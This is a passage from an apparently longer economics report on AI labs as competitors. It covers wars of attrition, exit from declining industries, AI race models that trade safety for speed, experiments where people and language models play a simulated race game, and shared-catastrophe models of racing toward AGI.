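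Private prizes also remove the odd result if the labs look alike from outside. In the earlier case, each lab's private prize is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000. In the symmetric equilibrium, a lab with a larger prize always holds out longer. If both labs spend 100 a year, a lab with a prize of 500 gives up after 1.9 years and a lab with a prize of 800 after 8.1 years. Averaged over all possible prizes, the two labs together spend 333, the same as in the all-pay auction.

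When labs look different from each other, reputation can matter more than the actual prize. Myatt studied two players whose private prizes come from different ranges, and found that the one who seems weaker almost always quits at the start, even if its actual prize is larger. To get a single equilibrium, he added a tiny chance that a player tries to quit and fails. Two other small changes, including a very distant time limit, gave the same result. Labs would therefore have good reason to spend money on seeming committed. Myatt also concluded that the war of attrition cannot by itself explain long fights. However, these results hold only if the added change is extremely small. With a larger one, the weaker-looking player leaves quickly but not instantly, and players who look almost equal still fight.

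Market conditions that rise and fall at random might rule out attrition too. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2021), in *The Absence of Attrition in a War of Attrition under Complete Information*, model two firms that differ only in their exit value, the amount each gets by leaving. Each firm has a threshold, the market level at which it would leave if it expected its rival to stay forever. The firm with the better exit value has the higher threshold. In a mixed equilibrium, both firms would have to randomise between staying and leaving at the same market levels, but each is willing to do so only below its own threshold. Because the thresholds differ, no such equilibrium exists. Instead, one firm leaves when the market falls to its threshold. This can be the firm with the better exit value or, if the difference is small, the other firm.

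Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2023), in *The War of Attrition under Uncertainty*, replied that this proof leaves out a kind of randomising in which a firm could quit with some probability each time the market touches one particular level, and never in between. They constructed such an equilibrium, in which firms with different exit values do fight, as long as the difference is not too large. While the fight lasts, the two firms' share prices move in opposite directions, because one firm's value peaks when the other is most likely to leave. This prediction would be hard to test at Alphabet or Meta, whose share prices also depend on large advertising businesses.

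In practice, weaker contestants often do keep fighting. Agastya and McAfee (2006), in *Continuing Wars of Attrition*, mention the small software company Netscape, which fought Microsoft over web browsers in the 1990s. They model such a war as a series of battles in which each side chooses its effort and the front moves towards the loser. A side that faces ruin would rather lose later than now, so it may fight the next battle even if it expects to lose the war. Both sides try harder as either one gets close to winning, and in some equilibria they stop fighting in the middle and settle for a draw. This fits a lab with no other business better than it fits a division of a large company, which would survive a defeat. (A lab might also stop because it fears a catastrophe, which a later section covers.)

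### Cash, debt and resale value

A lab with more money than its rival can win a war of attrition without spending it all. Suppose everyone knows that one lab has cash for twelve years and its rival for ten, and that each spends 100 a year to compete for a prize it values at 600. After year four, the richer lab has less than six years to wait before its rival runs out of money. Waiting costs it less than 600, so it will not quit. The poorer lab therefore has no reason to stay beyond year four. This means the richer lab never has to wait more than four years, so it will not quit at any point, and the poorer lab should leave on the first day. Levin uses this reasoning to show that no equilibrium has a long fight that ends when one side is sure to run out of money.

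OpenAI and Anthropic have not dropped out, even though Google and Meta have more money. One reason is that, as in the dollar auction, new investors can raise a lab's cash limit. They will probably do this only while they think the lab can win, so the limit depends partly on investors' beliefs about the contest.

Debt shortens the time a company can hold out, because the company has to pay interest whatever happens. Debt can also correct a tendency to stay too long. *A Theory of Takeovers and Disinvestment* (Lambrecht and Myers, 2007) models companies in declining industries. In the model, managers of companies with too little debt always close too late without the threat of a takeover. Generous severance pay may speed up closure, and a takeover by a corporate raider makes it happen at the right time. These pressures are weak at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes.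 A lab that borrows heavily, or depends on a company that does, should leave sooner.

Long contracts have the opposite effect, because a lab compares the prize only with the costs that quitting would save. Suppose two labs each value winning at 600 and spend 100 a year, but one has signed contracts that commit it to paying 60 of the 100 even if it quits. Staying therefore costs that lab only 40 a year more than quitting. In Levin's version with a 1% chance of a type that never quits, the rival without such contracts leaves at the start 94% of the time. A non-cancelable contract is therefore a much more convincing threat than an announcement. If both labs sign such contracts, neither gains an advantage, and the contest in the mixed equilibrium lasts an average of 7.5 years instead of three.

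Resale value makes quitting more attractive. If winning is worth 600 in total and a lab that quits can sell its chips and sites for 200, its prize is only 400. Chips also lose value with age. If the resale value falls by 50 a year, waiting costs the lab 150 a year rather than 100. Two equal labs in this position would each initially quit at a rate of 37.5% a year, more than double the original rate. If the resale value instead rose by 50 a year, the initial rate would be only 12.5%. The increase in chip rents in early 2026 therefore raised what an owner could get by leaving, but it also made waiting cheaper for as long as owners expected further increases.

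Georgiadis and colleagues' model suggests that a company whose data centres are easy to rent out should leave the race before one whose assets have no other use. xAI's lease of Colossus 1 to Anthropic fits this only in part, because xAI is still competing.

### Why the field shrinks to one more than the number of places

When several labs compete for N places at the frontier, *The Generalized War of Attrition* predicts that N + 1 will be left fighting, provided that a lab's costs end when it quits. Klemperer (2000), in *Why Every Economist Should Learn Some Auction Theory*, explains the result using the revenue equivalence theorem. Under this theorem, two contests cost the contestants the same on average if, in both, the highest-value contestants always win and a contestant with the lowest possible value expects to break even.

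Suppose five labs compete for one place, and each has a private prize between 0 and 1,000. In an ordinary auction with rising bids, the winner would pay the second-highest prize, which averages 667. By the theorem, the five labs also spend an average of 667 in total on their war of attrition. Once only the two labs with the largest prizes are left, the theorem applies to them as well, so from then on they spend, on average, the smaller of their two prizes. That is the second-highest of the original five, which again averages 667. The last two labs' spending from that point therefore accounts for the whole total, so the other three labs must have quit at once.

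The reason is that a lab in third place can win only if two rivals leave before it does. Shortly before its planned exit, the chance that two rivals will leave in the time remaining is negligible, so the lab would save money by leaving earlier. The same reasoning applies to that earlier date and to every date before it. Klemperer points out that the result cannot be literally true, because the weakest labs cannot instantly learn that they are the weakest. It is the limit as the costs that remain after quitting shrink towards zero.

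Five labs now compete at the frontier, which would match the prediction if the market had room for four. If it has room for only one or two, something in the model is wrong. One possible error is the assumption that a lab stops paying when it quits. Levin works through a case with three players and one prize in which a player that quits still pays half its costs until the contest ends. If each player values the prize at between 0 and 1,000, total spending averages 750, compared with 500 if quitting ended all costs. The highest of the three valuations also averages 750, so on average the players together gain nothing. A lab might be in this position if, after quitting, it had to keep a smaller research team going until its rivals stopped fighting.

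### Shrinking and growing markets

Size can be a disadvantage when demand is falling. Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1985) showed in *Exit* that if two firms have the same unit costs and cannot shrink gradually, the larger one leaves a declining industry first.

An example with data centres shows why. One company has ten and the other has four. Each data centre costs 10 a year to run, and a company must keep all its data centres open or close them all. Each open data centre earns the current level of demand minus the number of data centres open. Demand starts at 30 and falls by 1 a year. With all 14 open, both companies start to lose money in year 6. Alone, the larger company would start to lose money in year 10, and the smaller one in year 16. The smaller company therefore knows that its rival must leave by year 10. It would lose 32 by waiting until then and earn 72 afterwards as the only survivor,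 so it waits. The larger company foresees this and leaves in year 6.

Large firms can avoid this outcome if their size makes them cheaper to run, but Ghemawat and Nalebuff's numerical examples suggest that the cost advantage may have to be surprisingly large. *The Devolution of Declining Industries* (Ghemawat and Nalebuff, 1990) later dropped the all-or-nothing assumption and let firms close capacity gradually. In that model, the larger firm cuts back first until it is the same size as its rivals. This version is closer to AI, since a cloud company can cancel one site and keep the rest.

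The evidence from other industries is mixed. *Exit from Declining Industries* (Lieberman, 1990) examined 30 chemical products and found that most of the firms that left were small and that small plants closed more often. But among plants of the same size, those owned by large firms with several plants were more likely to close. Large firms cut back more readily, as the theory predicts, but they did not usually leave first.

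In a growing market, this argument has no starting point. Suppose demand in the example starts at 20 and rises by 1 a year. Both companies lose money for four years, at a total cost of 8 per data centre, and after that both are profitable. There is no date by which the larger company has to leave, so the smaller one cannot count on outlasting it. Each would still like the other to quit early, but neither has to quit if it can finance its losses. The larger company needs 80 and the smaller one 32, so access to capital matters more than size itself. AI revenue is growing, so Ghemawat and Nalebuff's prediction would become relevant only if demand fell or if the companies built far more capacity than customers wanted. (A later section covers the labs that have actually left.)

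### American cinemas in the 1950s

Economists have rarely measured what a war of attrition costs. Takahashi (2013), in *Estimating a War of Attrition*, did so for American cinemas, which lost customers as households bought television sets. Most cinemas had one screen and mostly fixed costs, so they could stay open or close but not shrink. The data cover 9,768 cinemas open in 1949, in 2,606 counties with at most ten cinemas each. Of these cinemas, 1,836 had closed by 1955. The share that closed was about 9.5% in counties with one cinema, 13.7% in counties with two and 15.1% in counties with three.

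Takahashi adapted Fudenberg and Tirole's model to more than two firms and falling demand. Each cinema knows what it would gain by closing but not what its rivals would gain. If its rivals stay open long enough, it gives up on outlasting them and closes. Cinemas without local competition had nobody to outlast, so their closures show how quickly television reduced demand. The number of cinemas in each county in 1949 helps show how much competitors reduced one another's profits. Takahashi then chose the values that made the model best reproduce the observed closures, and used it to simulate what would have happened under other conditions.

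Competition delayed closures by 2.7 years on average, compared with the schedule that would have maximised the cinemas' combined profits. The version published two years later, Takahashi (2015), has the same average. In the median county, the delay cost the cinemas 4.9% of their profits. 96.3% of the delay came from cinemas that were still covering their costs, including the income they gave up by staying open. They had no reason to close just because their rivals would have earned more. The other 3.7%, about five weeks, came from cinemas that stayed open at a loss because they did not know when their rivals would give up, which is a war of attrition in the strict sense. In counties with two cinemas, that part of the delay was about eight weeks.

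These figures depend on the model, which assumes that cinemas behaved as the theory predicts. The model reproduced the exact number of closures 59% of the time in counties with two or three cinemas, but only 23% of the time in counties with more than five. Takahashi notes that the cinemas' lost profits were not necessarily a loss to society, since late closures gave customers more choice.

The losses were small largely because demand was falling, which made waiting more expensive every year and left the survivor with a shrinking business. When Takahashi simulated the same markets with constant demand, the delay caused by uncertainty about rivals rose from eight weeks to 1.8 years in counties with two cinemas. He suggests that fights over new technologies are closer to this case, with large losses building up over time. Rising demand for AI makes the survivor's prize even larger, but it may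 also let both rivals become profitable before either has to give up.

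## Early models of a race to general AI, and an experiment

In the all-pay auction and war of attrition models, labs compete only by spending money. A lab can also get ahead by skipping safety work, which saves time but makes a serious accident more likely. Two early models of an AI race examine how much safety the teams give up and how many teams take part. Both concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can solve any kind of problem a person can, and assume that the first team to build it gains a lasting advantage.

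### Giving up safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) models a race between n teams. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AGI. That AGI works with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

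A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AGI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AGI works. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity, and it ranges from 0 to 1. At 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If every team took full precautions, winning would be worth e more than losing, so e acts as the prize.

Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and μ (mu) equally likely. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, that rarely changes who wins, but if μ is 0.1, it nearly always does.

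Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Each extra win is worth es, because the team gets s when it wins and s(1 − e) when an equally careful rival does. But the team also makes a disaster more likely in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it d/n. The gain and the cost balance when

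s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take full precautions.

With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. With n teams, the chance is (n − 1)/n. In a standard Tullock contest, n equal labs together spend that same share of the prize's value, but the teams in this model give up safety instead of money.

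The teams gain nothing as a group by skimping on precautions, because the most capable team wins just as it would if everyone took full precautions. Unlike a losing bid in an all-pay auction, a losing team's lack of precautions harms nobody, because that team never finishes its AGI. In that respect the race is closer to an ordinary auction, except that every team suffers if the winner causes a disaster.

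### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability but not their rivals'. Each team then chooses

s = c / (e(n − 1) + 1)

or full safety if this exceeds 1, so weak teams take the most risk.

If all capabilities are public, only the gap between the top two teams matters. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and e is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the second team could overtake it by going just below 0.5. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.5 to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.4. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.6. The second team would then have to go below 0.3 to overtake, which would be worth less to it than the 0.3 it gets from letting the leader win. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by e, up to a maximum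 of 1.

The table uses their formulas to give the chance of disaster when μ is 1.

| Each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| All capabilities | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less hostility makes the race safer in every row, and more teams make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close has to cut corners on safety to stay ahead.

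Extra teams can instead lower the chance of disaster if capability matters much more than shortcuts and each team knows only its own. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought the first row was close to reality, because nobody knew how hard AGI would be or which route would lead there. Labs now release new models every few months and outside testers rank them, so the last row is probably closer. If so, the danger depends mainly on how far ahead the leader is. Compute that widened its lead would let it take more care, while compute that helped the second lab catch up would make both less careful. The model does not include spending, since teams in it cannot buy capability.

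These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or e for real labs. A value of 1 for e seems too high for a company, whose owners and staff would lose money if a rival succeeded but could die in a catastrophe. If μ is 1 and no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, five teams take full precautions whenever e is 0.2 or less. The argument that racing makes labs reckless therefore depends on either fairly strong hostility or a technology in which shortcuts bring a large advantage.

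Armstrong and colleagues suggested steering research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks, and reducing hostility by sharing discoveries and merging projects. They also suggested that teams agree to take more care than they would in equilibrium, though they did not model how teams would enforce such agreements.

### An all-pay contest for general AI

Naudé and Dimitri (2020) asked how a government could reduce the number of teams, because Armstrong and colleagues had found that more teams usually mean more danger. They modeled the race as an all-pay contest in which luck plays a part and each team's bid is its investment in research. The payoff from the race is 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. Teams differ in their cost per unit of research and in their maximum chance of success, which no amount of investment can exceed.

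A simple formula with these features shows how entry works. Let a be a team's maximum chance, x its investment, Y its rivals' combined investment and b a number that is larger the harder AGI is to build. The team succeeds with probability

a × x / (b + x + Y)

Because of b, it is possible that nobody succeeds. If winning is worth V and a unit of research costs k, investing the first unit pays only if

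V × a / k > b + Y

The left-hand side measures how competitive a team is. Suppose two strong teams each have a value of 1,000. If b is 0, they invest 500 in total, and a third team joins only if its value is above 500. If b is 500, the third team's value must be above 809. This supports Naudé and Dimitri's first result, that only the most competitive teams take part, and shows how difficulty can keep weaker teams out.

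They also inferred that the number of teams is unlikely ever to be very large, because AGI is so hard to build. That follows only if the teams are unequal. Twenty equal teams with values of 1,000 would all join and invest a small amount each, even if b were 500. A large minimum outlay, such as the price of a data centre, would limit the number of equal teams, but that requires an extra assumption.

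Naudé and Dimitri also considered an intermediate prize, because a losing team's research may still have commercial value. They concluded that such a prize attracts more teams and makes it more likely that someone builds AGI, which makes public control more urgent. The formula leads to the same conclusion if the prize's value depends on how much a team invests. When b is 500, for example, the two strong teams' combined chance of success would rise from 38% to 48% if every team could recover a fifth of its investment. A fixed sum for the loser would have the opposite effect on two teams that are already competing, because it reduces the difference between winning and losing.

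They also found that more teams take part if the most competitive one wants to maximise its chance of success instead of its profit. This is harder to reproduce with the formula above, in which such a team would invest more, raising Y for everyone else and keeping more of them out.

### Taxes, public procurement and the number of labs

Naudé and Dimitri recommended taxing AI, which would make winning less valuable. In the formula, a tax on the prize lowers every team's competitiveness by the same proportion while b stays the same, so the weakest teams leave first. If b is 0, they all invest less and nobody leaves. A tax on profit that let teams deduct all their research costs would not change anyone's behaviour. (A later section works through taxes and second prizes in the other models.)

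Their other recommendation was public procurement, in which a government buys the technology. They expected this to lower the payoff from winning, raise the amount of research needed to compete and encourage teams to co-operate. The payoff would fall only if the government's contract replaced the winner's other income. If the winner could still sell to everyone else, the contract would make the prize larger. Strict technical requirements would work like a higher b and keep weaker teams out. The contest does not cover co-operation, because each team in it chooses its investment separately.

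The teams also don't decide anything about safety, so the claim that fewer teams are safer comes entirely from Armstrong and colleagues, who found an exception to it. A tax could improve safety more directly if a government shared the proceeds widely, because losing would then be less bad relative to winning, which amounts to a lower e.

The number of labs today fits the forecast, but the forecast is so vague that this is only weak evidence for it. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) finds that the five frontier labs, all American, had the most compute in 2025 and 2026. The Future of Life Institute grades leading developers on safety, and its summer edition covered nine, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* lists six notable Chinese companies. Together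 with the five American labs and the French company Mistral, which is also in the safety index, they make twelve.

Five and twelve are both "not very large". It is more telling that developers with much less compute have stayed in the race. The entry condition allows this if their research is cheap enough for the progress it brings. They may also be competing for the intermediate prize, since a company can earn money from a good model without being first to AGI.

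### An experiment with people

Both models assume that teams play their equilibrium strategies. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a simplified AI race game for money. In August 2026, a second experiment gave the same game to language models and compared them with the human players.

Two players each run a company. In every round, both choose at the same time between safe development, which moves them 1 step forward, and unsafe development, which moves them 1.5 steps. After the fifth round and each later one, the race has a 20% chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end gets 100 points, and tied players split them. Players also earn a small number of points each round: 1 each if both play safe, 2 each if both play unsafe, and otherwise 2.4 for the unsafe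 player and 0.6 for the safe one.

Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player chose the unsafe option. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a nine-round race, two players who always play safe tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player wins by half a step and can expect 103 points when the maximum risk is 60%, or 99 when it is 90%, so the temptation is strong even at the highest risk. But if both always play unsafe when the maximum risk is 90%, they can expect only 6.8 points each. Against a rival who always plays unsafe, a player would do better to play safe once and then copy the rival's moves. That player stays half a step behind, cannot suffer a setback and collects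 about 17 points.

Fernández Domingos and Han analysed a reduced game with four simple strategies. At a maximum risk of 10% or 60%, both players always play unsafe in equilibrium. At 90%, both start safe and then copy each other, so they stay safe throughout.

They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. The prize was worth £2. From the second round on, people chose unsafe 64% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 56% at 60% and 56% at 90%. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would predict unsafe play. Neither prediction was correct. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players chose unsafe significantly more often than the others.

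The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. The odds that a player would play unsafe more than doubled if the opponent had just done so. But in the type of regression the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for differences between pairs, the effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance. If the effect is real, it could start a race to the bottom even among people who dislike risk.

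The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is even weaker. After a round in which both had played safe, players who were further behind were more likely to choose unsafe, but this was statistically significant only in the version of the analysis that accounted for their first move (p = 0.048, compared with 0.113 without it). After playing unsafe themselves, players who were further behind were estimated to be less likely to choose unsafe again.

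### The same race with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play against copies of themselves and compared 60 player records per model with those of the 340 people. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

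Responses to risk differed in ways the averages don't show. The table gives the share of unsafe moves for five of the models. Its first row comes from a version of the four-strategy game in which successful strategies spread through a population. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Maximum risk of a setback | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
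| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 came closest to the theory's all-or-nothing pattern. It played unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. It played unsafe 33% of the time on average, which suggests that it had already switched to safe play at 60% risk, where the theory still predicts unsafe play. The switch increased its earnings, because at that risk two copies that both play safe earn more than two that both play unsafe.

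GPT-5.4-nano's average was almost the same as people's, but it played differently. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves into eleven types. People used all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly worked out the current state of a race only 37% of the time and the expected earnings only 17% of the time. Those scores cannot be applied to a much stronger model such as Claude Opus 5.

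The researchers tried prompts that described the company's executive as anything from very cautious to very fond of risk. The most risk-loving description raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points over the most cautious one, depending on the model. A model's choices in this game are therefore poor evidence of a fixed attitude to risk, since they depend partly on how its role was described.

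Races with three, four and five players roughly tested the prediction that more teams mean more danger. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. But the payments in each round also changed with the number of players, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size.

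### From players to companies

The experiment with people gives some reason to expect that a lab will relax its precautions after seeing a rival do so. It cannot show that competition causes the unsafe choices, because every player had a rival. Unsafe moves also earned more points in every round, whatever the other player did, so some people may have chosen them for that reason alone.

Players in the experiment could not quit or spend more to go faster, so their choices provide no evidence about wasted spending or the timing of exit, the main predictions of the all-pay auction and the war of attrition. A company decides more slowly than a person playing for £2, and its lawyers, board, customers and regulators can all object. The results for language models would apply directly to companies only if companies let such models decide how much safety work to do.

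The loser in the game is also completely protected from setbacks, which explains why staying slightly behind can be the best plan. A real lab in second place can still release a faulty model and suffer for it. A setback in the game also harms only the player who has it, whereas a disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves every team with nothing.

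## Models in which racing labs share the risk of catastrophe

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team loses if the winner's AGI causes a disaster, but teams cannot divide a budget, wait for a better moment or slow down together. Economists have since built models that keep the shared disaster and let labs do some of these things. These economists try to explain why a lab would race towards a technology its own managers consider dangerous, and how much of the danger comes from competition.

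These models assume that taking safety precautions slows a lab down. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the usual example of a company that delays a release for more testing and loses customers to a less cautious rival. It also notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is limited evidence on how well these work in the long term.

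### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that each divide a fixed amount of resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of "doom", a catastrophe that hits every firm. The paper finds that splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts some spending from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

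A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Each firm's chance of coming first equals its share of the industry's total spending on speed. Coming first is worth 1 if the AGI is safe, and doom is worth −4 to every firm. The chance of doom is 10% plus half the share of its resources that the winner spent on speed, so a winner that spent 20% of its resources on speed has a 20% chance of causing doom. Firms do not care how long AGI takes.

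With three firms, each spends 21% on speed in equilibrium. If one firm spends one percentage point more, its chance of coming first rises by 1.05 points. Coming first is worth 0.79 more than losing, so its average payoff rises by 0.0083. But in the third of races it would have won anyway, catastrophe becomes half a percentage point more likely, and would leave it 5 worse off (the loss of 4 plus the forgone prize of 1). This lowers its average payoff by 0.0083, which cancels the gain, so the firm has no reason to change its spending.

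A firm with more rivals wins less often, so it suffers less often from its own lack of caution. It also has more to gain from overtaking, because its rivals' combined chance of winning is higher. In the example with N firms, the incentive for speed relative to safety is proportional to (N − 1)/N.

| Number of firms | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of resources spent on speed | almost 0% | 16% | 21% | 25% |
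| Chance of doom | 10% | 18% | 21% | 22% |
| Value of coming first | 0.50 | 0.09 | −0.03 | −0.12 |
| Value if a rival comes first | – | −0.73 | −0.82 | −0.90 |

### The critical market size

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, even the winner of a three-firm race expects to lose from AGI. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only below a critical market size. Above it, they race even though AGI has a negative expected value.

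They do so because stopping would not protect them. In the example, a firm that dropped out while its two rivals carried on would expect a payoff of −0.82. If it races, it has a one-in-three chance of getting −0.03 instead, which raises its average payoff to −0.56. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her school's news service, that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Such a firm is like the company in the auction section that spends heavily on a race it would have paid to prevent, except that here the racing itself creates the loss.

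The critical number of firms depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the prize. If each firm lost 1 instead of 4 in a catastrophe, coming first would be worthwhile however many firms took part. Nobody knows the real ratio, so we cannot use the model to determine whether five frontier labs are too many.

If all three firms agreed to a common rule that they spend almost nothing on speed, each would expect a payoff of −0.10 instead of −0.56. Bueno de Mesquita said that companies may support regulation out of self-interest, because a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety. This would explain why some AI executives call for regulation while spending billions on development. A company might also call for regulation because it wants rules its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, a motive the model does not include.

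A firm can sometimes reduce the risk of catastrophe on its own by making a binding promise to spend less on speed. If one of two firms commits to spending 10% on speed instead of 16%, the other firm's best reply is to cut its own share to 13%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 18% to 16%, and both firms are better off. The rival slows down partly because losing to a careful firm is less dangerous.

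In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they make it safer only when the number of firms is below the critical size. Above that size, they make it less safe. One possible reason is impatience, which the example leaves out. Firms that expect to gain from AGI want it soon, while firms that expect to lose want to delay it. Extra resources shorten the wait, which weakens both the motive to rush and the motive to delay, so the first group becomes more careful and the second less careful. A limit on chips could therefore raise the risk in an industry with two labs and lower it in one with ten.

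### When the shared loss cancels out

In the calculation above with three firms, the gap in expected payoff between coming first and losing is 0.79, or the 79% chance that the AGI is safe multiplied by the prize of 1. The possible loss of 4 from doom is the same whoever wins, so it does not affect how much a firm wants to win.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a whole model on this cancellation. Two players, which Tan treats mainly as the United States and China, decide when to deploy an AGI. Suppose that deploying costs 100, that the AGI is safe with a probability of 80%, and that a failure costs each side 1,000. A safe AGI is worth V to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side. Their expected results are

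first to deploy: 0.8 × V − 0.2 × 1,000 − 100

second: −0.2 × 1,000

Being first is better when 0.8 × V is more than 100, which means V is above 125. This threshold does not depend on the size of the loss from a failure, and would still be 125 if the loss were 10,000 instead of 1,000. But the first side expects a profit only if V is above 375, and the two sides together expect to gain only if V is above 625. Tan calls the range between 125 and 375 the "suicide region". If V is 200, the side that deploys expects to lose 140, and it deploys because it would expect to lose 200 if the other side did so first. A larger loss from catastrophe widens this region because it raises the level of V at which deployment is profitable but not the level at which racing starts.

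The argument compares deploying first with being beaten, but leaves out the case in which neither side deploys. If V is 200, that case gives both sides zero, which is better than either of the other results. A side that expects its rival to wait should therefore wait too, and the size of the catastrophe then matters a great deal. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes the situation before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way each side assumes the other will go ahead. That reply depends on what each side believes, which monitoring could change. Tan accepts that a leader that can verify its rival is far from ready would go back to weighing harms and benefits.

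The cancellation also requires the chance of failure to be the same whoever deploys. If one side thinks its own AGI would be safe 80% of the time and its rival's only 75%, its threshold falls from 125 to 62.5. If the loss from a failure is 2,000, the threshold falls to zero, so the side that fears catastrophe most has the strongest reason to hurry. Tan cites Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have all justified competing at the frontier partly by the danger of leaving it to others.

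In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm's own choice between speed and safety changes the chance of doom, so the harm from doom does restrain the firm. If that harm were 8 instead of 4 in the earlier example, two firms would each spend 9% on speed instead of 16%. When firms share the catastrophe, fear of it doesn't affect their decision to try to win, but it still affects how much risk they take.

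Tan's remedies make the two sides' results differ again. A liability of 2,000 that falls only on a side whose AGI fails would raise the threshold to 625, the level at which the two sides together start to gain. Guaranteeing the second side 40% of the value would do the same. A government could not collect the liability after an extinction, so Tan suggests that developers post the money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate. Tan admits that nobody could post the full amount, which is twice one side's loss from global ruin.

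Competition can also make firms wait too long. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, and that this race to the bottom is more likely when their technologies are similar. Firms may instead delay so that they can learn from a rival's experiments without taking the risk themselves. This is possible only if they can still learn from the first mover's failure, which they cannot do if that failure causes global ruin, as in Tan's model.

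### How much danger a month of delay must remove

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much faster labs would advance when competing than under a common rule. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends a fixed 5% of its compute on safety research and chooses how to split the rest between customers and capability research.

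Slower development is safer in this model because safety research continues in the meantime. A year of this research removes about 64% of the danger at every later stage. However, slower development also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems already in use. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only prolong that exposure, and even a common rule would not slow development.

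Gan measures danger by adding up the hazard rate over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^−H, so a hazard of 1.39 corresponds to 75%. If three labs racing at full speed all took a month longer, the hazard would fall by 0.083, which Gan writes as 8.3%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%. Each further month of delay reduces the danger by less, because there is less left to remove. Labs therefore slow down only until another month would reduce the danger too little to be worth it to them.

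To find that point, suppose one of the three labs finishes a month before its rivals. It gains in two ways.

- It receives its profits a month earlier, which is worth 0.25% at the assumed discount rate of 3% a year.
- Its chance of winning the market rises from 33.3% to about 35.0%. Winning adds three times what the lab is worth without the prize, so the better odds raise its expected value by 2.5%.

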